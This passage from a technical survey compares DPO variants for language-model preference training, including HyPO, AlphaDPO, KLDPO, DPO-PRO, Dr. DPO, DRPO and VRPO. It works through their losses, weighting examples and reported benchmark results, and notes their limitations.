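| without home advantage | 36.8 | 39.6 |
| with home advantage | 36.9 | 41.0 |

DPO averages 32.1. The home advantage barely changes the average with the ordinary reference and adds about 1.5 points with the better one, which is small enough to be noise. Most of the extra gain comes from the better reference.

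On Llama-3-8B Base, clipping alone has an LC of 28.8, below SimPO's 30.7 and TR-DPO's 31.8. HyPO overtakes them only with the better reference, which requires running SimPO first. The "zero extra overhead" claimed for HyPO in the slides is therefore true of the clip but not of the full recipe.

The ablation doesn't include ordinary DPO with the SimPO-trained reference. In Pan and colleagues' experiments with Pre-DPO, a reference of that kind raised DPO's score on three of four models without clipping. A better reference also leaves fewer pessimistic pairs to clip. So the 4.7 points measure what clipping adds to ordinary DPO, and clipping could add less within the full method.

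*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* provides an outside test, with a much less favourable result. DPO with the reference margin clipped at zero had an LC of 23.9 and a raw win rate of 17.9 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 34.0 and 28.4 for CPO, the paper's proposed method. In Yuan and colleagues' ablation, clipping alone averages about 45 on the same model. A gap that large must come mostly from differences in data and training, so absolute scores are not very comparable between the two papers.

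### Where clipping can do harm

Clipping treats the label as correct whenever it conflicts with the reference. Yuan and colleagues concede that clipping may therefore amplify severe label noise.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a pair has a wrong label and a reference margin of −20. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, and training pushes it towards the worse answer.

| Policy margin | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
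|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| +20 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Once the policy rates the two answers as equally likely, HyPO's update is still about four times as strong as DPO's. The stronger update helps on a correctly labelled pair, but it harms the policy on a mislabelled pair like this one.

How often this happens depends on the data. By the earlier estimate, which assumed that 10% of all labels are wrong, between 7% and 12.5% of pessimistic pairs are mislabeled. At that rate, the clip acts mostly on correctly labeled pairs. Someone with noisier data could clip only the pairs where an independent reward model also scores the chosen response higher, though nobody appears to have tested this. Yuan and colleagues suggest adaptive thresholds or a learned gate as future work.

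They also present HyPO as a partial fix, because it keeps the reference on optimistic pairs, where the reference prefers the chosen response. They keep it for stability, since the reference is supposed to hold the policy near a trusted starting point. But on these pairs, keeping the reference makes the policy move further from where it started. If the policy and reference margins are both +10 and β = 0.1, DPO and HyPO give the pair a weight of 0.50, whereas a loss without a reference would give it 0.27. Any stability HyPO gains from the reference must therefore come from something else, perhaps from how the updates on different pairs interact.

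### SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference

AlphaDPO builds on Wu and colleagues' interpretation of SimPO, mentioned earlier, as DPO with a uniform reference, U. If the vocabulary has V tokens, a response of |y| tokens has probability V^(−|y|). The reference margin is then

log U(y_w|x) − log U(y_l|x) = (|y_l| − |y_w|) · log V.

The paper's theorem treats β times this quantity as a constant and identifies it with SimPO's target margin γ. But the formula depends on the difference in length, which varies from pair to pair.

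With a uniform reference over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, every extra token in the chosen response lowers the reference margin by 11.8. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and β is 0.1, the DPO logit (the number inside σ) rises by about 118, and the pair gets almost no weight. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the pair keeps nearly full weight throughout training. DPO with a literally uniform reference would therefore train mostly on pairs whose chosen response is shorter.

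In their proof, Wu and colleagues say that γ is constant because the two responses come from "distinct subsets of the vocabulary". But two answers to the same prompt share most of their words, and the proof gives every token the same probability. In a separate remark, they say that the responses' probabilities differ because a reward model scored one of them higher. That score explains which response is labelled the winner, but a reference that always favoured the labelled winner would not be uniform.

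Length normalisation removes the dependence on length, but it also reduces the uniform reference's margin to zero. The theorem then reduces to an equivalence between SimPO without γ and length-normalised DPO with a neutral reference. The target margin γ is a separate design choice, much like HyPO's home advantage. It can have a large effect. Setting γ to zero in AlphaDPO lowered LC from 58.7 to 51.2 in one Llama setting.

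### AlphaDPO's loss

Wu and colleagues object that SimPO applies the same target to every pair, however clear or doubtful the preference. They replace the uniform reference with an implicit one:

implicit reference ∝ U(y|x) · (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^α.

With α = 0, this is SimPO's uniform reference. A larger α raises the probability of responses that the policy has come to favour relative to the original reference. Substituting it into the DPO loss and adding three modifications gives

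L = −log σ(u − sg[γ + α · M*]), where

u = (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x).

Here M = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), the quantity that appears inside σ in the DPO loss. The modifications are:

- *Length normalisation.* As in SimPO, u uses average log-probabilities per token.
- *Z-score.* M* is M minus its mean over the training set, divided by its standard deviation. The adjustment therefore averages zero, and α sets its spread. At the first step, M is zero on every pair if the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so an implementation has to guard against dividing by zero.
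- *Stop-gradient.* The operator sg, familiar from TDPO2, covers the whole target. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by lowering the target, which means moving the policy's margin back down.

The adjustment is small. With α = 0.2, the highest value in the experiments, the target rises by 0.2 for a pair one standard deviation above the mean. That would change a weight of 0.50 to 0.55.

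### The reference margin has the wrong sign

Wu and colleagues describe α as a dial between two existing methods, with α = 0 giving SimPO and α = 1 "aligning with DPO". The second half is wrong, as a few lines of algebra show. Before length normalisation and the z-score, the AlphaDPO logit is

βΔ_θ − γ − αβ(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) = β(1 − α)Δ_θ + αβΔ_ref − γ.

The DPO logit is βΔ_θ − βΔ_ref, so the reference margin enters AlphaDPO with the opposite sign, and no value of α between 0 and 1 makes the AlphaDPO logit equal to DPO's. The z-score shifts and rescales M but doesn't change the sign with which the reference margin enters.

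At α = 1, the policy margin disappears from the logit, which becomes βΔ_ref − γ. If gradients flowed through the target, the gradient would be zero and the policy would not train. With the stop-gradient, each pair keeps pushing the policy towards the chosen response with the fixed weight σ(γ − βΔ_ref), however much the policy has already learned. DPO instead reduces a pair's weight as the policy's margin grows relative to the reference's.

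The reference U · π_ref^α does move from SimPO to DPO as α goes from 0 to 1, apart from the constant γ. Zhao and colleagues' RainbowPO does something close to this by mixing the reference margin with a constant.

The weights for two pairs illustrate the practical effect of the sign. The policy has improved by 2 on each pair. The calculation uses β = 1 and leaves out γ, length normalisation and the z-score.

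| Loss | Δ_ref = −3, Δ_θ = −1 | Δ_ref = 3, Δ_θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| HyPO | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| no reference | 0.73 | 0.007 |
| AlphaDPO, α = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.010 |

AlphaDPO stays close to the reference-free loss but pushes slightly harder on both pairs. It raises the target by the same 0.4 for both, since M depends only on how far the policy has moved. Unlike HyPO, it doesn't adjust for whether the reference ranked the pair correctly.

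AlphaDPO sets the highest targets for pairs on which the policy has moved furthest towards the chosen response, and lower targets for pairs on which it has moved less. Wu and colleagues intend this because they regard M as a sign of an accurate reward estimate. The lower targets help if those pairs are mislabelled. If the policy has moved less because the starting model strongly preferred the rejected response, the lower targets weaken the training signal needed to correct that preference. Pre-DPO also relies on the labels of such pairs being wrong, whereas HyPO relies on them being right.

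These errors don't invalidate the measured scores, because the loss is well defined and the experiments tested the loss itself. But the derivation gives no reason to expect the loss to work, so support for it has to come from the experiments. The derivation also gives a trainer no way to choose α based on how much they trust the reference. Raising α towards 1 does not restore DPO's pull towards the reference.

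### AlphaDPO against SimPO

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four setups, all starting from instruction-tuned models. The second Llama setup, v0.2, uses a stronger reward model to rank the training responses.

| Setup | β, γ, α in AlphaDPO | SimPO, LC | AlphaDPO, LC | SimPO, raw | AlphaDPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5, 0.15, 0.05 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
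| Llama-3-8B v0.2 | 10, 0.4, 0.2 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10, 0.4, 0.05 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 66.1 |

AlphaDPO leads in every row, with SimPO second in LC each time. AlphaDPO's average LC lead over SimPO is 2.25 points, although the paper gives an average of 3. The raw win rates differ by 0.1 to 1.5 points. *AMaPO* (2025), which presents another method with a separate margin for each pair, lists standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.6 points for the raw win rates of its 8-billion-parameter models. By that measure, the raw gains are indistinguishable from noise. The LC gains are better evidence, mainly because all four favor AlphaDPO.

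AlphaDPO's advantage over SimPO does not depend on length normalisation. With neither method using it, AlphaDPO still beat SimPO by 1.5 to 2.0 points in all four setups. On Llama-3-8B v0.2, however, removing length normalisation lowered both methods' scores by more than 6 points, and AlphaDPO only matched DPO at 51.1.

Differences in tuning may explain part of the lead. Wu and colleagues searched the same number of combinations of settings for each method (24, before varying the learning rate), but the values of β they tried for SimPO stopped at 8, while AlphaDPO used 10 in two of its four setups. AlphaDPO's final values of γ (0.15, 0.4 and 0.6) also don't appear in the paper's search list for it, which contains 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

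The recommended defaults are β = 10 and α = 0.05, while γ needs the most careful tuning. Wu and colleagues list the extra hyperparameter as a limitation and note that the best settings differ between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

### How much AlphaDPO owes to the reference

The ablations remove or change one part of the method at a time. These are the LC scores for two of the setups.

| Variant | Llama-3-8B v0.2 | Mistral-7B |
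|---|---|---|
| AlphaDPO | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| without stop-gradient | 2.7 | 27.2 |
| without z-score | 56.5 | 32.1 |
| γ = 0 | 51.2 | 31.9 |
| U · π_θ^α (no reference model) | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| U · π_ref^α (reference with DPO's sign) | 56.3 | 28.6 |
| U only (SimPO) | 55.6 | 30.2 |

The stop-gradient is essential on Llama, where removing it all but destroys the model. On Mistral, the same change costs about 5 points.

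The variant without a reference model is the most informative for hedging. Its target depends only on the policy's own probabilities, and it gains 1.6 points over SimPO on Llama and 1.4 on Mistral, compared with 3.1 and 2.1 for AlphaDPO. Using the reference model therefore adds 1.5 and 0.7 points, differences too small to establish that it helps.

A further variant, U/π_ref^α, uses the reference with AlphaDPO's sign and leaves the policy out. On Llama it scored 56.3, the same as the variant with DPO's sign, so the reference margin probably contributes little useful information there. On Mistral, AlphaDPO's sign did better, with an LC above 32 compared with 28.6. The sign error seems to have helped in that case by pushing against the reference.

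Outside evidence for pair-by-pair targets is mixed. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some support to the idea that one γ can't suit every pair. When they trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on pairs whose two responses had similar rewards, while on pairs with a large difference it fell from 31.5% to 30.2%. But most of the improvement came from lowering γ from 6 to 3, and both values are well above what anyone recommends.

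In *AMaPO*, removing the adaptive part of the margin lowered LC from 26.4 to 20.7 on Llama-3-8B Base but raised it from 46.1 to 47.2 on the Instruct version. All of AlphaDPO's main results are for instruction-tuned models, the kind on which *AMaPO* found no benefit.

Fan and colleagues also criticise AlphaDPO for keeping SimPO's two sensitive settings, adding a third, and bringing back the reference model that SimPO removed. Their own method needs no reference model. It divides the difference between the two average log-probabilities by the size of their sum, which cancels β and leaves one setting to choose. Its win rate was 12% higher than AlphaDPO's in relative terms on Mistral-7B Instruct and slightly lower on Llama-3-8B v0.2. They also find that AlphaDPO's rewards for chosen and rejected responses both fall during training, so the margin widens only because the rejected response's reward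 falls faster.

### Two hedges without an adversary

The papers don't compare HyPO and AlphaDPO directly, and their published scores can't be used to rank the two methods. Both groups trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on preference data released by Meng and colleagues, yet the LC score for plain DPO is 35.1 in Yuan and colleagues' paper and 20.3 in Wu and colleagues'. That 15-point gap is larger than any gain over SimPO that either paper reports for its own method.

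Neither paper solves an explicit min-max problem. HyPO's clip equals the worst case over two candidate margins, as shown earlier, but Yuan and colleagues define no uncertainty set and derive no worst-case guarantee. AlphaDPO doesn't fit a worst-case interpretation even loosely. An adversary trying to increase the loss would only raise the target, but AlphaDPO's adjustment averages zero across the data, so whenever it raises the target on some pairs, it lowers it on others.

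## Robust objectives for errors in the data, the labels and the sampling model

Unlike HyPO and AlphaDPO, several other versions of DPO hedge against a worst case. These methods are called robust, but most leave the reference unchanged and address unrepresentative data, uncertain labels or badly estimated rewards. It matters to a trainer which error each one addresses, because some make the policy depend more on a bad reference.

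The DPO logit is u = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref). The DPO loss on a pair is log(1 + e^(−u)), and u = 0 when the policy's margin still equals the reference's.

### Shifts in the data: WDPO and KLDPO

A preference dataset records some people's judgments of some responses, and the model's eventual users may want something else. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) treat each example (a prompt, two responses and a label) as a draw from one distribution. They train the policy to minimise the average DPO loss under the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the data distribution. The reference model is part of the loss, so it stays the same whichever distribution is worst.

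WDPO measures that distance with the Wasserstein metric, the lowest cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other. The adversary can therefore alter the examples slightly. For a small radius ρ, the worst case is approximately

DPO loss + ρ · √(average of ‖∇_z ℓ‖²),

where ∇_z ℓ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the example itself. The penalty favours policies whose loss changes little when the data change a little. It is expensive, because training has to differentiate a gradient. The paper tests only KLDPO on its largest model, citing computational constraints.

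KLDPO uses a KL ball around the dataset, so the adversary can only reweight the examples. The worst-case weight of example i is proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ), where ℓ_i is the example's loss and a smaller τ puts more weight on high-loss examples. With τ = 1, two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 get weights of 0.29 and 0.71.

In the largest experiment, a reward model labelled responses to HelpSteer2 prompts, and the Llama models trained on this data were then tested on standard benchmarks. IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, MATH contains competition problems, and MUSR tests multi-step reasoning.

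| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO's gains on IFEval and MATH are large, but on the 8-billion-parameter model it loses eight points on MUSR. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores before preference fine-tuning. An accuracy of 3% on MATH is very low for an instruction-tuned model of that size, so KLDPO may mostly have avoided damage that DPO caused.

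The values of τ are surprisingly small. At τ = 0.01, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. If these weights are applied literally, most of each update comes from very few pairs.

A smaller experiment tests the intended use more directly. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the evaluation moved away from it, while both robust methods stayed stable.

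This protection comes with a weaker guarantee on estimation error. For a simplified class of policies, the paper proves that the error of the robust methods shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples. The corresponding rate for DPO is n^(−1/2). Halving the bound takes four times as much data for DPO and sixteen times as much for the robust methods. The paper does not settle whether a better analysis would close the gap.

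*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation distance instead, and applies it to both DPO and two-stage RLHF. It focuses mainly on changes in the prompts. Within each batch, the adversary can move a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest. In a batch of eight with ρ = 0.25, the pair with the highest loss would count three times as much as usual, and the two with the lowest losses would not count.

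None of this helps with a pessimistic reference, and KLDPO can make premature satisfaction worse. The earlier pair with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1 has a DPO loss of only 0.127, although the policy still ranks it wrongly. With τ = 1, KLDPO would give it 0.57 times the weight of a pair that training has not moved, whose loss is 0.693. DPO had already reduced this pair's gradient, and the adversary reduces it further. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

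### Uncertain preference probabilities: DPO-PRO

An adversary who can change the whole data distribution may concentrate on prompts or responses that hardly matter. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that trainers can control how they collect prompts and responses, but that collecting more data does not eliminate disagreement and error in the labels. Its method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets the adversary change only the preference probability.

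The trainer supplies an estimate q of the probability that raters prefer y_1 to y_2. The adversary may replace it with any p for which

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q).

The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst case is always at one end of this interval. If u is positive, meaning that the policy has moved towards y_1, the adversary lowers the probability to q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or to zero if that is negative. If u is negative, it raises the probability by the same amount, up to 1. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the lower end is 0.67. The formula can be substituted directly into the loss, so DPO-PRO needs no inner optimisation or approximation.

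The paper shows that the result is DPO plus a penalty for confidence where raters disagree. The penalty also reveals what the method assumes about the reference. The losses for the two possible labels, log(1 + e^(−u)) and log(1 + e^u), differ by exactly u. Away from the limits at 0 and 1, the added term is therefore

√(ρq(1 − q)) · β · |Δ_θ − Δ_ref|.

This penalises any difference between the policy margin and the reference margin. In the earlier example with 80% agreement, β = 0.1 and Δ_ref = −20, DPO has its optimum at −6.1. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 has its optimum at −12.8, because it trusts the labels less and the reference more. If only 60% of raters agree, the interval includes one half, and the best policy keeps the reference's margin of −20. DPO-PRO is thus a poor choice for someone who trusts the labels and doubts the reference. (The simplified penalty and these figures are derived here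 from the paper's formula.)

In the main experiment, a reward model supplied preference probabilities for UltraFeedback, and the researchers partly reversed them before training Phi-3-mini. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the same reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen response.

| Method | No reversal | 30% reversal | 60% reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
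| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO has the best reward-model scores at every noise level, but at 30% noise, both DPO and Dr. DPO score higher.

The 60% column is an unusual test because its training probabilities favour the wrong response on every pair. A true preference probability of q* becomes 0.6 − 0.2q*, which always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary's interval therefore includes one half on every pair, so the loss is lowest when the policy keeps all of the reference's margins. DPO-PRO performs best here because it learns almost nothing from the misleading labels. That is the right behaviour, but it relies on a decent reference.

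A second experiment, on writing reward functions for a maternal health programme, is hard to interpret. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without added noise to 63.9% with 30% reversal. Noise should not help that much, so the scores probably vary a lot between runs.

The method also needs graded labels. If each pair has a single yes-or-no label, then q is 0 or 1, so the interval has no width and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. The trainer can estimate q from several raters' votes, repeated queries to a judge model or the scores of a reward model. The trainer can also replace the labels 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε, but then every pair gets the same interval width.

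### Reversed labels: Dr. DPO

Dr. DPO, the main proposal of Wu, Xie and colleagues, is for datasets in which some pairs have the chosen and rejected responses the wrong way round. With h = log σ(u), the log-likelihood of a pair's label, its loss is

−β′ · log E[exp(h/β′)],

where E is the average over pairs. This is a second use of their distributionally robust framework, separate from their argument about β. A very large β′ gives ordinary DPO.

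The paper describes this as optimising against the worst case, but the adversary is missing again. The derivation looks for the distribution near the data that *maximises* the log-likelihood, which is the most favourable distribution for the policy. It gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(h/β′), so pairs that the policy already fits count more. KLDPO does the reverse, as two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 illustrate (β′ = τ = 1):

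| Method | Weight on the easy pair | Weight on the hard pair | Average loss under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| KLDPO (worst case) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Dr. DPO (best case) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Optimism makes sense if hard pairs are hard because their labels are wrong. At the recommended β′ = 1, exp(h) is σ(u), so Dr. DPO's loss is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the policy assigns to the labels. A pair's gradient is then proportional to σ(u) · σ(−u), which is largest at u = 0 and falls off in both directions. Dr. DPO therefore gives little weight to pairs whose labels strongly contradict what the policy has learned from the other data. At u = −3, for example, its gradient is only 18% as large as at u = 0, whereas DPO's is 1.9 times as large.

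Wu, Xie and colleagues tested this by reversing pairs in the HH dialogues and training Pythia-2.8B. With 40% of the pairs reversed, GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen responses in 61.7% of comparisons, against 49.0% for DPO. The best of the other methods, rDPO, corrects the loss for an assumed rate of wrong labels and scored 53.5%. Dr. DPO scored only 56.7% with the original labels, so at least some of the 61.7% must be luck or an artefact of the judge. Its ranking accuracy fell as noise increased, as expected, from 66.2% to 58.8%, but was higher than DPO's at every noise level.

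The independent results for DPO-PRO fit this account. In those experiments, Dr. DPO was the best method when 30% of the preference labels were reversed and most were still correct. It was the worst at 60%, when it would have reinforced the incorrect majority.

KLDPO is therefore the better choice if the high-loss pairs are correct but rare, for instance because they come from a minority of users, and Dr. DPO is better if they are mistakes. A trainer can check which is the case by relabelling a few hundred of the pairs with the highest loss, as described earlier for pessimistic pairs.

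### Pessimism about rewards

Two methods from 2026 put the uncertainty in the reward. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, allow each response's estimated reward to be wrong by up to κ. The worst case subtracts κ from every reward, and by the usual derivation the robust policy is

robust policy ∝ DPO policy · exp(−κ/β).

Applying this requires no retraining. When β = 0.1 and two answers are equally likely under the DPO policy, but only one has an uncertain reward with κ = 0.1, that answer's probability falls from 50% to 27%.

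The radius κ comes from a graph whose nodes are responses and whose edges show how many times two responses were compared, so a rarely compared response gets a large κ. This method suits small problems in which the same few actions recur. In a gridworld, a toy navigation task, the robust policy scored 0.609 against 0.570 for DPO, with 73% fewer constraint violations. In language-model data, the same response is rarely compared often enough to build such a graph.

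The language-model test instead used an ambiguity score, which reduces the probability of responses to ambiguous prompts. On HH, ranking accuracy stayed at 58%, while the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses widened slightly, from 21.97 to 23.05 at the stronger of two settings. Neither figure measures whether the model's answers improved.

*LatentCP-DPO*, posted in November 2026, calibrates its uncertainty with held-out labels. A pilot DPO run scores the possible outcomes for each pair, and a calibration set determines which outcomes count as plausible. For pairwise data, the result is simple:

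- If only one response is a plausible winner, the policy should prefer it with probability 1 − γ/α, where α and γ are the chosen error levels.
- If either could win, the policy should keep the reference's margin (u = 0).

With γ/α = 0.1, the objective never favors a u above log 9 ≈ 2.2. As with DPO-PRO, being cautious about the labels keeps the policy closer to the reference.

The main experiments use levels α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 for rankings of six responses. In the pairwise version, a γ/α ratio of two thirds would make u = 0 the best value on every pair, so γ must be less than half of α.

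Training Qwen3-8B with the method on Nectar, a public dataset of ranked responses, produced prediction sets 2.78% smaller than DPO's at the same target coverage. Pairwise accuracy was almost the same, at 66.6% against DPO's 66.5%. The gain is small for a procedure that needs a pilot run, a calibration set and more unlabelled responses. The paper also proves that the method's conservatism can leave a bias that more unlabelled data won't remove.

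### When another model wrote the responses

The methods so far assume that a suitable reference is available. A different problem, fault (c) in the earlier list, is that the reference may not be the model that wrote the responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues address this with doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), which uses a technique from medical statistics.

DRPO trains the policy to maximise its total preference, the probability that its response is preferred to one from μ, the model that generated the data. There are two obvious ways to estimate this probability from the dataset.

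The *direct estimator* uses a preference model g, which predicts how likely one response is to beat another. The trainer samples new responses from the policy, uses g to compare them with the responses in the dataset, and averages the results. Errors in g therefore make the estimate wrong.

The *importance-sampling estimator* reuses the human labels. A response that the policy would write twice as often as μ should count twice, so each response y gets the weight w(y) = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), using the reference in place of μ. The estimate is half the average weight of the winning responses. It needs no preference model, but it is wrong if the reference differs from μ.

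DRPO starts from the direct estimate and adds a correction:

½ · average of (w(y_1) − w(y_2)) · (Z − g(y_1, y_2)),

where Z is 1 if the rater preferred y_1 and 0 otherwise. If g is right, Z − g averages zero for any pair of responses, so wrong weights do no harm. If the reference equals μ, the weighted average of Z − g is exactly the error that g causes in the direct estimate, and adding it removes the error. The combination is therefore consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as data accumulate, if *either* component is right.

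In a small example, there are two possible answers, A and B, and μ writes each half the time. The policy writes A 80% of the time, and raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, so the policy's true total preference is 0.56. The wrong reference gives A a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the wrong preference model assigns a 50% chance that raters prefer A to B.

| Estimator | Both right | Wrong reference | Wrong preference model | Both wrong |
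|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Direct | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doubly robust | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

With both components wrong, the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.02, because its error is proportional to the product of the two components' errors. But that product can be large when both errors are large. If the wrong reference gave A a probability of 0.1, the doubly robust estimate would be 0.89, much worse than the direct estimate of 0.50.

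The same product appears in Xu, Ye and colleagues' bound on how far the policy trained with DRPO falls short of the best policy. The reference model's error enters this bound only multiplied by the preference model's error, whereas it appears alone in the DPO bound described earlier.

### Experiments with a deliberately wrong reference

To test the estimator, Xu, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on film reviews, had it write pairs of continuations, and used a sentiment classifier as the rater. They then estimated how often a DPO-trained policy would beat the fine-tuned model. The wrong reference was the same model before fine-tuning, and the wrong preference model returned random numbers. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors.

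| Number of pairs | Both right | Wrong reference | Wrong preference model | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.7 | 25.9 | 15.8 | 51.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 12.9 | 21.4 |

With a wrong reference, the error keeps falling as data accumulate, as the theory predicts, but at 3,000 pairs it is still more than four times the error with the right reference. Double robustness removes the bias in the long run but does much less to reduce the variance. With a wrong preference model, the error hardly falls after 1,000 pairs, probably because the experiment caps the importance weights at 100, which introduces its own bias.

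This test was unrealistically favorable in one respect, because the "right" preference model was the classifier that had produced the labels, and no trainer has access to that.

The evidence for training is less direct. Xu, Ye and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, with a public 1-billion-parameter model as the reference. The model's developers had fine-tuned it on a filtered part of the data, so it was not the model that generated the summaries in the preference pairs. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred DRPO's summaries to Dr. DPO's in 72.5% of comparisons, to rDPO's in 65.0%, and to those of ORPO, which uses no reference, in 57.5%. DRPO also beat CPO, which replaces the reference with a uniform one, in 90.0% of comparisons, so avoiding the reference model doesn't by itself explain why ORPO came closest. The experiment never varied the reference, so it can't show how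 much of DRPO's lead comes from tolerating a bad one.

Clipping limits what the guarantee covers in practice. The weights are ratios of whole-response probabilities, which vary enormously, so the training code clips them to between 0.04 and 2.5. For a response of 200 tokens, a weight reaches the upper limit once the policy's log-probability exceeds the reference's by an average of 0.005 per token. Beyond that, the exact reference probability no longer affects the weight, and the clipping may account for part of the robustness.

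Second, the DRPO objective still penalizes KL divergence from the reference. In the theorem, the penalty's weight β shrinks to zero, but the experiments use β = 0.04. A reference that ranks good answers low therefore still makes it harder for the policy to favor them.

DRPO also takes more compute than DPO. It needs a preference model and two or three new responses per prompt at every update, which brings its compute close to that of PPO.

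### A related method that reduces variance

Ye and colleagues add a similar correction to the DPO loss itself. Their method, VRPO (variance-reduced preference optimisation), trains an auxiliary preference model first. It then minimises

The objective is the loss on the human labels, minus the loss on the same responses when the auxiliary model labels them, plus the loss on new responses from the reference model, also labelled by the auxiliary model.

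If the reference model generated the data, the last two terms have the same average and cancel, but they still reduce random variation in the loss because the second term varies with the first. If the auxiliary model is right, the first two terms cancel on average, leaving the third, which is a loss on correctly labelled responses, even if those responses come from the wrong model.

The main aim is to reduce variance when the Bradley–Terry model or the policy's implicit reward is too simple. Double robustness is a by-product that requires both to be correctly specified. In the DPO version, π_ref generates the new responses and supplies the margin Δ_ref inside the loss, but double robustness covers only the first role. An error in Δ_ref does the same damage as in DPO, even with a perfect auxiliary model.

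Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on the HH dialogues, using a reference fine-tuned on the same dataset. A GPT judge preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature, and to Dr. DPO's in 53% to 64%. In a film-review experiment, the average reward was about 0.95 out of 1 when the reference and the auxiliary model were both right, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was right, and below 0.8 when neither was.

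On TL;DR, with a reference trained on filtered data, VRPO still beat DPO, but by a smaller margin than on HH. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to the misspecified reference, and note that DPO's gain over the SFT model was also smaller on TL;DR. Their explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in task and dataset. Repeating the TL;DR run with a reference fitted to the full data would show whether the reference was the main cause.

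VRPO takes less compute than DRPO during training. The reference is frozen, so the trainer can generate and label the extra pair for each prompt in advance, though the policy then has to score about twice as many responses.

### Removing bias or bounding the loss

Double robustness and min-max training handle uncertainty about the reference model differently. In the example with answers A and B, suppose the trainer knows only that μ writes A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The importance-sampling estimate of the policy's total preference is 0.67 at one end of this range and 0.50 at the other. A min-max approach uses 0.50, which is safe as long as the range contains the true probability. But the true value of the total preference is 0.56, and the min-max estimate stays at 0.50 however many pairs are collected. The doubly robust estimator approaches 0.56 even with the wrong reference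 model, provided that the preference model is right. If both models are wrong, there is no advance bound on its error.

Double robustness suits a trainer who has two independent sources of information and good reason to trust one of them. Independence matters because a preference model trained on the same mislabelled pairs will repeat their errors, and a correct reference would then help DRPO reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones. Min-max training suits a trainer who can't be sure of either source but can estimate roughly how wrong they might be.

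In the table below, "reference" means the model that supplies Δ_ref or the KL penalty. Every method relies on it in that role, so none replaces the checks on Δ_ref described earlier.

| Suspected error | Method | What it assumes is correct | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future users or prompts differ from the data | KLDPO, or the total-variation version | The labels, especially on hard pairs, and the reference | Reweighting each batch |
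| Small changes in the examples themselves | WDPO | The labels and the reference | Differentiating a gradient |
| Preference probabilities are uncertain | DPO-PRO | The prompts, the responses and the reference | Graded labels from several votes or a judge |
| A minority of pairs are reversed | Dr. DPO | Most of the labels, and the reference | One more setting, β′ |
| Few comparisons support some rewards | Robust DPO (Ahmed and colleagues) | The reference and the uncertainty radius | An uncertainty estimate for each response, no retraining |
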